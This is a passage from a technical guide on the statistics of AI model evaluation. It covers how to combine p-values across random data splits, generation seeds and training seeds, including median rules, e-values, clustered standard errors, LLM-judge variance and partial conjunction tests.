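In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Chernozhukov and colleagues also proposed median-combined confidence intervals for the size of an effect. Each interval runs from the median lower end to the median upper end across the splits. Combining doubles the permitted error, so the analyst has to start from 97.5 percent intervals to guarantee 95 percent coverage.

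In the Gaussian model with ρ = 0.5 and very many splits, the combined interval extends 2.24 single-split standard errors in each direction, and its actual coverage is about 99.8 percent. An interval that used the true distribution of the median would need only 1.39 standard errors in each direction for 95 percent coverage, so the combined interval is 62 percent wider than necessary. It is also 14 percent wider than the ordinary 95 percent interval from one split.

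If every split produces a different model, the intervals also estimate different quantities. In the developer's case, the 101 classifiers have 101 true accuracies, and the combined interval is meant to cover their median. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* explains that coverage of this median requires the quantities to be sufficiently concentrated, which can mean making the fitting part large relative to the testing part. That leaves fewer items for testing, which widens each interval.

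### Averaging e-values instead of p-values

An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. It is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null at fair odds, so a large e-value is evidence against the null. By Markov's inequality, an e-value of 20 or more has a probability of at most 5 percent when the null is true, and one divided by the e-value is therefore a valid p-value.

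E-values are easy to combine because the average of any number of them is also an e-value, even if they depend on each other. Vovk proposed averaging them to address the disagreement between analysts who split the same data differently. In Cox's problem, where one group may have a positive mean, the analyst estimates that mean from the fitting part of the data. The e-value is the probability density of the testing data if the estimate is correct, divided by their density if the mean is zero. Vovk averaged the e-values from 100 splits of each dataset and found that very little randomness remained.

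The developer can get a simple e-value by betting that the classifier is right 55 percent of the time. Each correct guess multiplies the payout by 1.1, and each wrong guess multiplies it by 0.9. The developer must choose the 55 percent before looking at the testing items. The three colleagues who had 115, 110 and 104 correct guesses out of 200 would get e-values of 7.4, 2.7 and 0.8. The average is 3.7, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.27, compared with 0.18 from doubling the median of their p-values.

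Vovk judges the evidence by a rule of thumb from the statistician Harold Jeffreys rather than by the strict conversion. Under this rule of thumb, an e-value of about 3.2 is comparable to a p-value of 0.05, and an e-value of 10 to a p-value of 0.01, so the three colleagues together have a significant result. But the rule of thumb does not keep the false-positive rate at 5 percent, and an analyst who needs that guarantee needs an e-value of at least 20.

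Even with the strict threshold, e-values can have more power than the doubled median. The doubled median is a crude bet on each split that pays 2/α if the p-value is at most α/2 and nothing otherwise, and it rejects the null hypothesis when the average payout reaches 1/α. A payout that increases smoothly with the strength of the evidence can be more efficient. In the Gaussian model with ρ = 0.5 and a bet designed for exactly the true effect, averaging very many splits gives a power of 0.11, 0.83 and 0.96 at μ = 1.5, 2.5 and 3, compared with 0.26, 0.78 and 0.93 for the doubled median.

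The average e-value can require more splits than the median, because a few splits with very large e-values may dominate it. For the bet designed for μ = 2.5, it takes about 2,200 splits to reduce the standard deviation of the average to 10 percent of the average itself. The analyst must also choose the bet before knowing the size of the effect, while the median rule works with any standard test that gives a p-value.

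### How the methods compare

The power figures in the table are worked examples from the Gaussian model with a correlation of 0.5 and a one-sided level of 0.05. They assume unlimited splits, except for the single split. The first figure is for μ = 1.5 and the second for μ = 2.5. The amounts of computation are for 400 items and 101 splits unless the table gives another number.

| Method | Guarantee | Power | Repeatability | Computing cost |
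|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single split | Any number of items, if the p-value is valid | 0.44, 0.80 | Poor for middling effects | 1 fit |
| Twice the median | Any number of items and any dependence | 0.26, 0.78 | High with enough splits | 101 fits |
| Exchangeable median rule of Gasparin and colleagues | Any number of items, with splits in random order | 0.54, 0.91 | Limited, because early splits count permanently | 101 fits or fewer, with stopping allowed |
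| Simulated null hypothesis, as in Kravitz and colleagues | Exact if the null distribution is known | 0.68, 0.97 | High with enough splits and simulations | About 101,000 fits for 999 simulations |
| Rank-transformed subsampling of Guo and Shah | Large samples of independent items | Close to 0.68, 0.97 if the assumptions hold | High with enough splits and subsamples | About 60,700 fits, most of them small |
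| One round of cross-fitting | Large samples, if the correlation between folds is negligible | Often higher than a single split | Depends on the folds | One fit per fold |
| Repeated cross-fitting, as in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* | Large samples, with a separate method for comparing two models | Higher than existing alternatives in two applications | High with enough repetitions | One fit per fold and repetition |
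| Median-combined intervals | 95 percent coverage from 97.5 percent intervals, if the split-specific targets are close together | Intervals 62 percent wider than necessary | High with enough splits | 101 fits |
| Averaged e-values, as in Vovk | Any number of items and any dependence | 0.11, 0.83 with a bet designed for the true effect | High, but may need thousands of splits | One fit per split |

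## Which conditions must splits of evaluation items meet?

Every method for combining splits relies on sound results from each split. The twice-the-median rule has four conditions:

- Every split tests the same null hypothesis.
- If that hypothesis is true, each split's p-value is valid whatever the analyst fitted on the other part.
- The analyst draws the splits without regard to the outcomes.
- No tuning, at any stage, has used the outcomes of items in the testing part.

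The p-values need not be independent, and the ordinary median rule doesn't require them to be exchangeable either. If one of the four conditions fails, more splits won't help, because the median removes only the variation caused by random splitting. An error common to all splits, such as a difference in date between the two sets of texts in dataset inference, also shifts the median.

### Tuning on the testing part

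Meinshausen and colleagues use only the fitting part for the selection step, including the choice of its tuning parameters. In AI evaluation, tuning before the first split can break this rule. Suppose the developer with 400 answers tries 100 ready-made classifiers on all of them, keeps the best, and then tests it on 1,001 random splits. If the two model versions are identical and the classifiers' successes are unrelated, the doubled median p-value is below 0.05 about 17 percent of the time. With ten classifiers, this happens only 2 percent of the time, because doubling the median makes the test strict enough to offset a small amount of leakage. The developer can avoid the problem by choosing the best classifier separately on each fitting part.

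The developer can compute embeddings from all 400 answers, including those to the testing items, or strip the formatting from all of them, without using information about which version wrote which answer. These steps are harmless because, under the null hypothesis, the coin tosses that assigned the questions to the two versions are unrelated to the texts.

The splits must also be drawn independently of the outcomes. In the journal version of *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025) generate all their splits independently of the data. An analyst can still balance the two parts by topic or another characteristic known in advance, but shouldn't replace splits that give odd results. If the fitting program crashes on some splits, giving them a p-value of 1 is safest. Redrawing them would favor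 splits on which the program runs, and the proof of the median rule doesn't cover that.

In *Reply to*, a response to two comments on their paper, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025) simulated a researcher who tries five seeds and reports the largest estimate when the true effect is zero. Reporting the largest estimate raised the false-positive rate of a method based on a single round of cross-fitting from 0.40 to 1.66 percent, and its average estimate from 0 to 0.14. For the median of 100 splits, the false-positive rate rose from 0.00 to 0.01 percent and the average estimate rose to 0.03. Both methods were very conservative in this simulation, so neither had a false-positive rate above 5 percent.

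### Several questions about one passage

Evaluation items often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage in a reading test, translations of one question in a multilingual test, or paraphrases of one question in a robustness test. These groups cause two separate problems.

Related items should not end up on both sides of a split. Suppose an analyst trains a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer is correct. There are 100 passages with four questions each, the model gets half of the questions right, and the correlation between results within a passage is 0.5. Suppose also that the activations reveal only which passage a question is about. If the analyst randomly splits the individual questions into a fitting half and a testing half, about seven in eight testing questions share a passage with at least one fitting question. A probe that recognizes the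 passage and repeats the result of one of those fitting questions is right 75 percent of the time on these testing questions, and about 72 percent of the time overall. On new passages it would be right only 50 percent of the time. For 144 correct predictions out of 200, the binomial p-value is below one in a billion, and it will be tiny on nearly every split. To prevent this, the analyst should assign all questions about a passage to the same half.

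Even when splits keep each passage's questions together, the usual standard error is too small, because four related questions carry less information than four independent ones. With m questions per passage and a correlation of r between their scores, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)r times what the usual formula gives. For four questions and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 2.5 times as large, so the test statistic has a standard deviation of √2.5, or 1.58, instead of 1. A nominal 5 percent one-sided test, with its threshold of 1.645, then rejects a true null hypothesis about 15 percent of the time.

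The median rule tests each split at the 2.5 percent level, and with this error a split passes 11 percent of the time. The guaranteed limit on false positives therefore rises from 5 to about 22 percent, though the actual rate may be much lower. In the Gaussian model with many splits, the actual rate rises from 0.3 to 4 percent if the correlation between splits is 0.5, and from 1.4 to 8 percent if it is 0.8.

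Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups. For a paired comparison of two models, let d be the difference between their scores on a question, d̄ the average difference, and n the number of questions. The clustered standard error is

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ over groups (Σ within group (d − d̄))²].

The formula adds the deviations in each group before squaring, so deviations in the same direction produce a larger standard error. If the questions in a group are unrelated, the result is close to the usual standard error. Miller compared the two standard errors for Anthropic models' scores on three benchmarks. The last column of the table is a worked example that assumes a normal test statistic.

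| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error divided by usual error | False-positive rate of a nominal 5% one-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions sharing a passage) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 29% |
| MGSM (translations of one problem) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 19% |
| RACE-H (questions sharing a passage) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 7% |

The effect on a comparison of two models may be smaller or larger, because it depends on how the differences between their scores are correlated, rather than the scores themselves. Several sampled answers to the same question also form a group, and Miller warns against treating them as independent items.

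Whether a group matters also depends on what the test treats as random. The developer tossed a separate coin for each question, so under the null hypothesis the tosses are independent even if two questions paraphrase each other. If the developer had tossed one coin per passage and let the chosen version answer all four questions, the passage would be the unit of randomization, and the binomial test on single questions would be wrong.

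### How small can the testing part be?

Keeping groups together leaves fewer independent units for testing, and many tests are accurate only in large samples. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model fails on 5 percent of items, the alternative is a higher rate, and the testing part has 20 items. With a normal approximation, three failures are enough for a p-value below 0.025. The actual probability of three or more failures is 7.5 percent, so the median rule guarantees only that the false-positive rate is at most 15 percent. An exact binomial test requires at least four failures, which has a probability of 1.6 percent.

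Exact tests also require a minimum number of items. With five items and a coin-toss null hypothesis, the lowest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031. The median rule rejects at the 0.05 level only if the median p-value is at most 0.025, so it cannot reject here, however many splits the analyst draws.

A poor fit can also make the approximation inaccurate, for example if the fitted predictor barely varies. If this happens with probability γ, the limit for approximate p-values rises from α + 2δ to α + 2(δ + γ), where δ is again the largest error in the p-value's probabilities, according to *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*.

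### When each split picks a different prompt

The developer's classifier differs from split to split, but the null hypothesis is always that the two versions answer alike. The null hypothesis can differ between splits when the claim is about the fitted element itself. Suppose a developer has several new prompts and, on each split, picks the one that does best on the fitting part and tests whether it beats the current prompt on the testing part. One split may test prompt A, and another may test prompt B.

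The doubled median is still a valid p-value for the hypothesis that none of the prompts the procedure might pick is better than the current one. A rejection means at least one of them is better, but it doesn't identify which. Suppose the developer picks A on 40 percent of the splits and B and C on 30 percent each. If only B and C are real improvements, the 60 percent of splits that pick one of them can all pass. The rule can then reject even though A, the most frequent choice, is no better than the current prompt. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that the median test has power when the null hypothesis is false for most splits, and they interpret a rejection accordingly.

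The developer can name a particular prompt by using a convention from Meinshausen and colleagues. Each prompt gets its own list of p-values, with a 1 for every split that picked another prompt. Twice the median of that list is at most 0.05 only if at least half of all the splits picked the prompt and gave it a p-value of 0.025 or less. No further correction for the number of prompts is needed, because each split tests only one. On average, at most 2.5 percent of the splits give a p-value that low to a prompt that is no better. By Markov's inequality, at most 5 percent of datasets have such errors in half or more of their splits. In the example with A, B and C, no prompt can qualify.

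The same argument gives a minimum number of good choices. If 81 of 101 splits pass, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than half of the 101 (at most 50) are false passes, so the chosen prompt really is better in at least 31 splits.

Chernozhukov and colleagues offer an interval that describes the range of true improvements across splits. The analyst computes a confidence interval on each split, then takes the 25th percentile of the lower ends and the 75th percentile of the upper ends. In large samples, the resulting interval contains the true improvement for a randomly drawn split with probability at least 50 percent minus the error rate of the original intervals, or 45 percent for 95 percent intervals. Chernozhukov and colleagues also recommend reporting how much the estimates vary across splits. If the developer will deploy only one prompt, choosing that prompt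 once and testing it on new items is simpler.

### This benchmark or a wider population?

A p-value also depends on what the analyst regards as random. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as draws from an unseen "super-population", so the conclusion applies to that population. A claim about only the benchmark's own questions doesn't need this assumption. If each model gives the same answer every time it sees a question, the difference between their scores on those questions is known exactly and needs no test. Otherwise, the relevant randomness comes from variation in the models' answers.

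The developer's coin tosses support a conclusion about the 400 questions even if nobody sampled those questions at random. Extending the conclusion to other questions requires an argument that they are similar to the 400.

How much scores vary can depend heavily on the population a claim covers. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, measured the sources of variation in four language models' scores on XQUAD, a multilingual question-answering benchmark. The standard deviation between languages was 5 to 12 points, depending on the model. Within a language, resampling the test questions gave an average standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.2 points, and sampling new answers gave 0.4 to 0.8. A claim about languages in general therefore has to treat each language as one unit, however many questions it has, and a split must put all of those questions in the same part.

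Researchers disagree about whether random splits suit such wider claims. As Sälevä and colleagues recount, Gorman and Bedrick argued in 2019 for evaluating on several random splits to reduce false positives. Søgaard and colleagues replied in 2021 that random splits understate the variation, and favored deliberately difficult ones. The median rule suits random splits better. If one split tests on long texts and another on recent ones, the null hypothesis may differ between them, and a rejection then shows only that the null hypothesis is false for at least one kind of text.

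### Independent p-values from disjoint blocks

Random re-splits reuse the same items, but an analyst can also divide the dataset into blocks that share no items. Suppose the developer shuffles the 400 items, divides them into four blocks of 100, and fits and tests a separate classifier within each block. If the items are independent, the four p-values are too. The developer can then combine them with methods that assume independence, which would be a serious error for re-splits but have more power than the median.

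Fisher's method multiplies the sum of the logarithms of K p-values by −2 and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom. Stouffer's method converts each p-value to a standard normal statistic, adds these up and divides the sum by √K. For invented, independent p-values of 0.04, 0.09, 0.12 and 0.20, Fisher's method gives 0.016 and Stouffer's gives 0.005. Twice the median is 0.21, but the doubling protects against dependence between p-values, which isn't needed when they are independent.

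A disadvantage of blocks is that each classifier trains on only 50 items. The total number of testing items is still 200, the same as with one ordinary split. The method is therefore most useful when separate blocks already exist, for example because two teams collected their own questions.

Chaining the blocks makes better use of the data. The developer fits on the first block and tests on the second, then fits on the first two and tests on the third, then fits on the first three and tests on the fourth. This uses 300 items for testing. Each p-value is valid given everything in the earlier blocks, so Fisher's and Stouffer's methods still apply. Ordinary cross-fitting lacks this property because every block helps fit the classifiers tested on the other blocks.

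In *Reply to*, Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated a related sequential method, proposed by Wager, with 1,000 observations and a 5 percent significance level. With three blocks, its power was 63 percent, against 45 percent for a single split that used two thirds of the data for fitting. Both had false-positive rates close to 5 percent. Cross-fitting with the usual standard error had 81 percent power but a false-positive rate of 8.4 percent. The sequential result depends on how the analyst shuffles the items. Taking the median over 100 shuffles raised the method's power slightly, to 65 percent, and lowered its false-positive rate to 0.03 percent.

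Researchers disagree about whether to double the median at all. With eleven independent p-values, the undoubled median is at or below 0.05 under the null hypothesis only about six times in a million. If the p-values are all identical, the rate is exactly 5 percent. Chernozhukov and colleagues think that real splits are no worse than the identical case, and they now recommend against doubling, which reverses the advice in the earlier version of their paper. They found no counterexample in simulations that mimic empirical applications, but they concede that their condition is hard to derive from simpler ones. Their theorem also requires test statistics that are close to normal, which rules out cases like the earlier example with extreme outliers. Doubling is still the safer choice for small testing parts or scores with outliers.

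### Why not run a t-test on the scores?

Some analysts train two methods on each of 100 random splits, record the 100 differences in score, and run a single t-test as if these were independent measurements, instead of computing a p-value on each split. The standard error in this test shrinks toward zero as the number of splits grows, even though the number of items stays the same. If the splits are random halves whose results have a correlation of 0.5, a nominal 5 percent two-sided test rejects a true null hypothesis about 84 percent of the time with 100 splits and 98 percent of the time with 10,000. In 1998, Dietterich warned against t-tests on resampled scores.

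Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction that follows from the correlation between splits. Let S² be the sample variance of the J differences and ρ the correlation between any two of them. The t-test takes the variance of their average to be S²/J, but it is really about

S² × (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)).

Nadeau and Bengio's correction sets ρ equal to the share of items in the testing part, so ρ/(1 − ρ) is the number of testing items divided by the number of fitting items. With 100 splits, the corrected standard error is ten times the naive one if half the items are used for fitting, and 3.5 times if 90 percent are. The correction is approximate because the true correlation also depends on how much the fitted models change from split to split.

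In *Comment on "Generic machine learning inference on heterogeneous treatment effects"*, Imai and Li (2025) use a lemma by Nadeau and Bengio to find the variance for a single round of cross-fitting. With L folds, the variance of the average is the variance of one fold's estimate minus (L − 1)/L times the expected sample variance between folds. Averaging therefore reduces the variance most when the folds' estimates differ most. In their simulations, 95 percent intervals combined from 250 splits contained the true value almost 100 percent of the time. Their own intervals were also conservative, but less so, and took about one fortieth of the computation.

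Blocked cross-validation reduces the dependence by controlling which items the splits share. *We Need to Talk About Reproducibility in NLP Model Comparison* (Xue, Cao and colleagues, 2023) recommends a version with four equal blocks. The blocks can be paired into two halves in three ways, and each half is used once for training and once for testing, giving six fits. Training halves from different pairings share exactly a quarter of all items, while random halves share a quarter only on average. Every item appears in three of the six training sets. The paper cites earlier work in which this design gave a lower variance than six random half-splits.

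They contrast their design with the common practice of using eight times as many items for training as for testing, which makes the training sets overlap so much that additional splits barely reduce the variance. For each item, their design also leaves three models that haven't seen it and can vote on its label. In experiments on three language tasks, an estimate that uses both the votes and the plain average made comparisons between models substantially more reproducible.

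Blocked cross-validation gives a steadier estimate, but its six results still share items, so an ordinary t-test on them is invalid too. If each of the six tests gives a valid p-value for the same null hypothesis, the analyst can double the median of the six to get a valid combined p-value, however they depend on one another.

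## What changes when the repetitions are random seeds?

An analyst can also keep the items fixed and repeat the evaluation with new generation seeds or new training seeds. Each repetition gives a p-value, and the twice-the-median rule can combine these just as it combines p-values from random splits. The meaning of the combined p-value depends on the null hypothesis behind each individual one. New generation seeds leave that hypothesis unchanged. A new training seed produces a new model, so each p-value may be for a different pair of models, while the analyst usually wants to know about the training recipes.

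### New answers to the same items

Suppose an analyst runs two models eleven times on the same 500 questions. A paired test on each run gives eleven p-values. All eleven tests have the same null hypothesis, that the two models have equal expected scores over the population of questions and over the randomness in their answers. Each p-value is valid up to the usual large-sample approximation, so twice their median is valid too.

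It is a wasteful way to use eleven runs, though. The difference between the models' scores on a question has two variance components. The variance between items, B, arises because some questions suit one model better than the other. The variance within items, W, arises because a model's answer to the same question changes from run to run. If the analyst averages each question's difference over K runs and then does a single paired test on the N averages, the variance of the mean difference is

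(B + W/K)/N.

Miller derives this formula for one model's score and recommends testing the question-level averages. The spread of these averages already includes the noise that remains after K runs, so the ordinary standard error is correct and the p-value doesn't need doubling.

As an example, let B be 0.05 and W be 0.20. Their total, 0.25, agrees with Wang's rule of thumb for models that answer about half the questions correctly. Their ratio is also realistic, since Wang found that on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from sampling questions was typically less than half the standard error from sampling answers. The table gives the power of a one-sided test at the 0.05 level for two possible true differences, assuming normal test statistics.

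| Method | True difference of 4 points | True difference of 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Twice the median of eleven runs | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| One test on item averages over eleven runs | 0.96 | over 0.99 |

For the smaller difference, the median rule with eleven runs does worse than a single run. The rule allows for the worst possible dependence between runs, but here the correlation between their test statistics is only B/(B + W), or 0.2. The item averages account for this dependence directly.

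Wang gives similar figures for HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem, typical models must differ by about 8 points for a paired test to reach significance at the 0.05 level. Averaging over many answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

The opposite mistake is to treat all 5,500 answers per model as independent items, which gives a standard error of 0.67 points instead of 1.17. A nominal 5 percent test then rejects a true null hypothesis 17 percent of the time. Combining the eleven p-values with Stouffer's method, which assumes independence, has the same effect. Chandrahas's software library offers clustered standard errors for this case.

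Miller advises against trying to remove the variation between runs by setting the model's sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. In one of Miller's examples, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every other becomes 0. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging over more runs cannot reduce it. For multiple-choice questions answered in a single token, an analyst can use the model's probability for the correct answer as the score, which has the same effect as averaging over infinitely many runs.

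The developer's classifier test needs a small adjustment if a coin toss assigns each question to one version and that version answers it eleven times. All eleven answers must stay in the same part of the split, and the developer averages the classifier's successes for each question. If the versions are identical, reversing a question's coin toss turns a success rate of, for example, 8 out of 11 into 3 out of 11. The developer can therefore get an exact p-value by randomly reversing the tosses many times.

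### More runs or more items?

The benefit of each extra run shrinks quickly. In the example with 500 questions, the standard error is 2.24 points with one run, 1.41 with four and 1.17 with eleven, and it can't fall below 1.00 however many runs are added. If new questions are available, they are a better use of the same computation. Testing 5,500 questions once each takes as much computation as eleven runs of 500, but would give a standard error of 0.67 points.

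Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reach a different conclusion for human ratings. They simulated ratings with distributions fitted to real datasets, including one on the toxicity of online comments, and found that 5 to 10 responses per item were often too few. For a fixed total, as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than fewer responses on more items. The difference probably comes from the metric, since one of their main metrics averages the responses to each item and takes the absolute distance between the model's average and the human average. Noise in either average inflates this distance for both models and hides the gap between them. Adding items doesn't remove this distortion, which doesn't affect a plain difference in accuracy.

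An evaluation can also draw a new item for every trial. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, test whether a language model picks a suitable software tool from a list to which outsiders have added misleading ones. Each trial draws a new request and a new sequence of misleading tools, and counts as a success only if the model picks a suitable tool in all ten rounds. They pool 1,000 trials from five seeds and compute a single Clopper-Pearson bound, an exact confidence limit for a probability. For example, 180 successes in 1,000 trials would give an upper limit of about 0.20.

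Pooling is correct here because every trial is an independent draw, and the five seeds only divide the trials into batches. The batches' success rates had an average standard deviation of 0.018. With 200 trials per batch and a success rate near 0.18, chance alone would give about 0.027, so there is no sign that the seeds added variation. If the 1,000 trials had been 200 requests repeated five times, the same calculation would have given too narrow a limit.

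### Repeated ratings from an LLM judge

Many evaluations use a language model as a judge to score other models' answers, and the judge's ratings also vary with its generation seed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two older OpenAI models compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6 percent of the votes went against the judge's majority. It took eleven votes for their majority to match the majority of all 50 with 95 percent probability. The answers in each pair were chosen to be similar in quality, so judges may be more consistent when one answer is clearly better.

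Averaging repeated ratings or combining their p-values shows only what one judge tends to prefer. Yagubyan's two judges agreed on 76 percent of the tasks even after 50 votes each. Each p-value is for the null hypothesis that this judge, with this prompt, gives both systems the same average score.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, works out what this implies for the number of ratings. With I items, J judges and R ratings of each answer by each judge, the error variance of a system's average score relative to other systems is

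V(system × item)/I + V(system × judge)/J + V(system × item × judge)/(I × J) + V(rerun)/(I × J × R).

The second term measures how much individual judges favor particular systems. It contains neither I nor R, so only more judges can reduce it. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating language learners' responses with language models, makes the same point about prompts, because a preference tied to one combination of prompt and model stays the same across runs.

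Anand estimated the terms from 350,000 judgments and expressed reliability as the share of variance in average scores that comes from real differences between systems, for which the usual target is 0.8. On items from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the reliability of one judge drawn from a panel of six current models could not exceed 0.798, however many items it rated. On three other sets of items, the limit was between 0.83 and 0.93. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly, in both orders, raised the limit to 0.986, so a single judge was enough to reach the target in that format.

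Repeated ratings can also look consistent because the service caches its answers. In Anand's first attempt, 99.8 percent of the repeated requests returned an identical stored response. An analyst who took the median of p-values computed from those ratings would have been combining copies of one number.

### A training seed shifts every item at once

When repetitions differ only in generation seed, answers are nested within items, because a model's third answer to one question is unrelated to its third answer to another. A training seed is crossed with the items, since one trained model answers all of them. A seed that happens to produce a slightly better model therefore tends to raise scores across the whole benchmark.

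A test on a single pair of trained models cannot detect that such a shift is noise, because it estimates the standard error from the variation between items and the shift is common to all of them. Wang notes that this is why an identity linking item-level variation to the variation between whole runs holds for generation seeds but fails for training seeds.

The p-value is still correct for the two models tested, so a developer who only wants to know whether the updated model they are about to sell differs from the old one needs no further training runs. But it can mislead an analyst who wants to conclude that one training recipe is better than another. The null hypothesis for that claim is that the recipes have equal average scores over all training seeds. Even when this is true, any two particular models will usually differ a little, and with enough items the test will correctly detect that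 difference.

Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, give an example from text summarization. They trained a standard model with 18 seeds and a newer method with 5, then compared the best model from each group. On a common measure of overlap with human summaries, the scores were 44.09 and 44.41, with a p-value below 0.0001. This is strong evidence that the two selected models differ, but only weak evidence of a difference between the methods.

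The median rule can fail badly when the repetitions are random seeds. Suppose two training recipes have the same expected accuracy, and the accuracy of a trained model varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each model's score also has a standard error of 0.2 points from the sampling of test items, and all errors are independent and normal.

The true variance of the difference between two trained models' scores is 2 × (1² + 0.2²) = 2.08, but the item-level test uses 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. The test statistic therefore has a standard deviation of √(2.08/0.08), or 5.1, instead of 1. It exceeds 1.96, the one-sided threshold at the 0.025 level, with probability 0.35. With three pairs of seeds, the doubled median is at most 0.05 if at least two pairs exceed the threshold, which happens with probability 3 × 0.35² − 2 × 0.35³, or about 28 percent. An analyst who accepts a win for either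 recipe errs about 56 percent of the time.

The table repeats the calculation for smaller benchmarks. The number of items is for models with 50 percent accuracy.

| Item standard error per model | Items | False-positive rate, one pair at the 0.05 level | False-positive rate, doubled median of three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 points | 2,500 | 12% | 2% |
| 0.5 points | 10,000 | 23% | 9% |
| 0.2 points | 62,500 | 37% | 28% |

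More items raise the false-positive rate because they shrink the test's standard error but not the variation between seeds. On the smallest benchmark, doubling the median p-value happens to be strict enough to compensate. On the largest benchmark, using eleven pairs instead of three would still give a false-positive rate of 15 percent. If the models answer the same questions, their item errors partly cancel in a paired test, which makes the test even more sensitive to differences between seeds.

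Real benchmarks vary in this respect. Wang ran item-level tests on pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If variation between items accounted for all the noise, about 5 percent of the pairs would be significant at the 0.05 level. The actual share was above 5 percent on a question-answering benchmark and below 5 percent on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test.

### Making the training run the unit of replication

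For a claim about recipes, each training run is one observation, however many items the model answers. In the worked example, the analyst can train three models with each recipe, compute each model's average score, and run a two-sample t-test on the six averages. If seed effects are normally distributed, the false-positive rate is 5 percent for any number of items. The test has 63 percent power to detect a 2-point advantage. Detecting a 1-point advantage with 80 percent power takes about 14 models per recipe, which is affordable for small models but not for the largest ones.

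The doubled median can also be valid for claims about training recipes, but only if each p-value already comes from several training runs, for example one t-test from each of several laboratories. Even then, it would rarely be the best way to combine the p-values.

Researchers disagree about whether seeds should count as noise. According to Sälevä and colleagues, Ulmer and colleagues recommended in 2022 that significance be based on repeated training runs, while Bethard argued the same year that developers should optimize the seed like any other setting. Bethard's position changes the recipe being tested more than the statistics. If a developer trains ten models and keeps the best, that selection is part of the recipe, so one observation consists of all ten training runs and the model selected from them.

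### Do most seeds show an effect?

Sometimes the analyst has a separate question about each seed. Suppose a developer applies a safety training method with eleven seeds and tests each resulting model against the same original model. As with splits that pick different prompts, a significant doubled median shows only that at least one of the eleven models differs from the original. It does not show that the method works for most seeds, even though at least half of the p-values must be low.

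Suppose five of the eleven models have a real effect, strong enough to give a p-value near zero every time, and the other six have none. The doubled median is at most 0.05 if at least six p-values are 0.025 or lower. Five always are, so only one of the other six needs to be. If those six p-values are independent and uniform, this happens with probability 1 − 0.975⁶, or about 14 percent. An analyst who takes a rejection to mean that most seeds produce a model with a real effect would therefore be wrong about 14 percent of the time in this case, even though the nominal level is 5 percent.

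Benjamini and Heller introduced the partial conjunction test in 2008 for this kind of claim. To show that at least u seeds have a real effect, the analyst must reject the null hypothesis that fewer than u do. *Powerful Partial Conjunction Hypothesis Testing via Conditioning* (2022) emphasizes that this null hypothesis covers u situations, from no seeds with a real effect to u − 1 of them. For a majority of eleven seeds, u is 6, and the median rule guarantees its error rate in only one of the six situations, the one where no seed has a real effect.

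The test ignores the u − 1 smallest p-values, because real effects could explain all of them even if the null hypothesis is true. It then combines the remaining n − u + 1 p-values with a rule f. As *A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies* (2025) sets out, the combined p-value should be valid and monotone, meaning that it never falls when one of the individual p-values rises. Bogomolov (2021), in *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis*, states the general conditions. The proof is short:

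1. If fewer than u seeds have an effect, at least n − u + 1 have none. Choose n − u + 1 of these.
2. Sort their p-values, and compare them with the n − u + 1 largest p-values overall. Each chosen p-value is no larger than the one at the same position in the second list.
3. Since f is monotone, its result for the chosen seeds is no larger than the reported result.
4. The null hypothesis is true for every chosen seed, so f gives a result of α or less for them with probability at most α. The reported result is therefore α or less with probability at most α.

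Applying f to the n − u + 1 largest p-values gives the same result as applying it to every subset of n − u + 1 seeds and taking the largest value. *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) explains that this shortcut avoids checking the subsets one by one. For a majority of eleven seeds, there are 462 subsets.

With Bonferroni's rule as f, the partial conjunction p-value is (n − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎, where p₍ᵤ₎ is the u-th smallest p-value. For a majority of eleven seeds, this is six times the sixth-smallest p-value, so the analyst can claim a majority if the sixth-smallest is 0.0083 or lower. This rule reduces the error rate from 14 to 4.9 percent in the example with five real effects. The median rule can also serve as f. Twice the lower median of the six largest p-values is twice the eighth-smallest overall, so the analyst can claim a majority if at least eight of the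 eleven seeds have p-values of 0.025 or lower.

The analyst can test u = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the first failure to get a lower limit, with 95 percent confidence, for the number of real effects. Suppose the eleven invented p-values from the earlier example, which run from 0.004 to 0.41, came from eleven trained models. Eight are below 0.05. Bonferroni's rule supports a claim of at least one real effect, and the median rule supports at least two. Fisher's method supports at least eight, but it requires independent p-values, and the p-values aren't independent if the models are tested on the same items or against the same original model.

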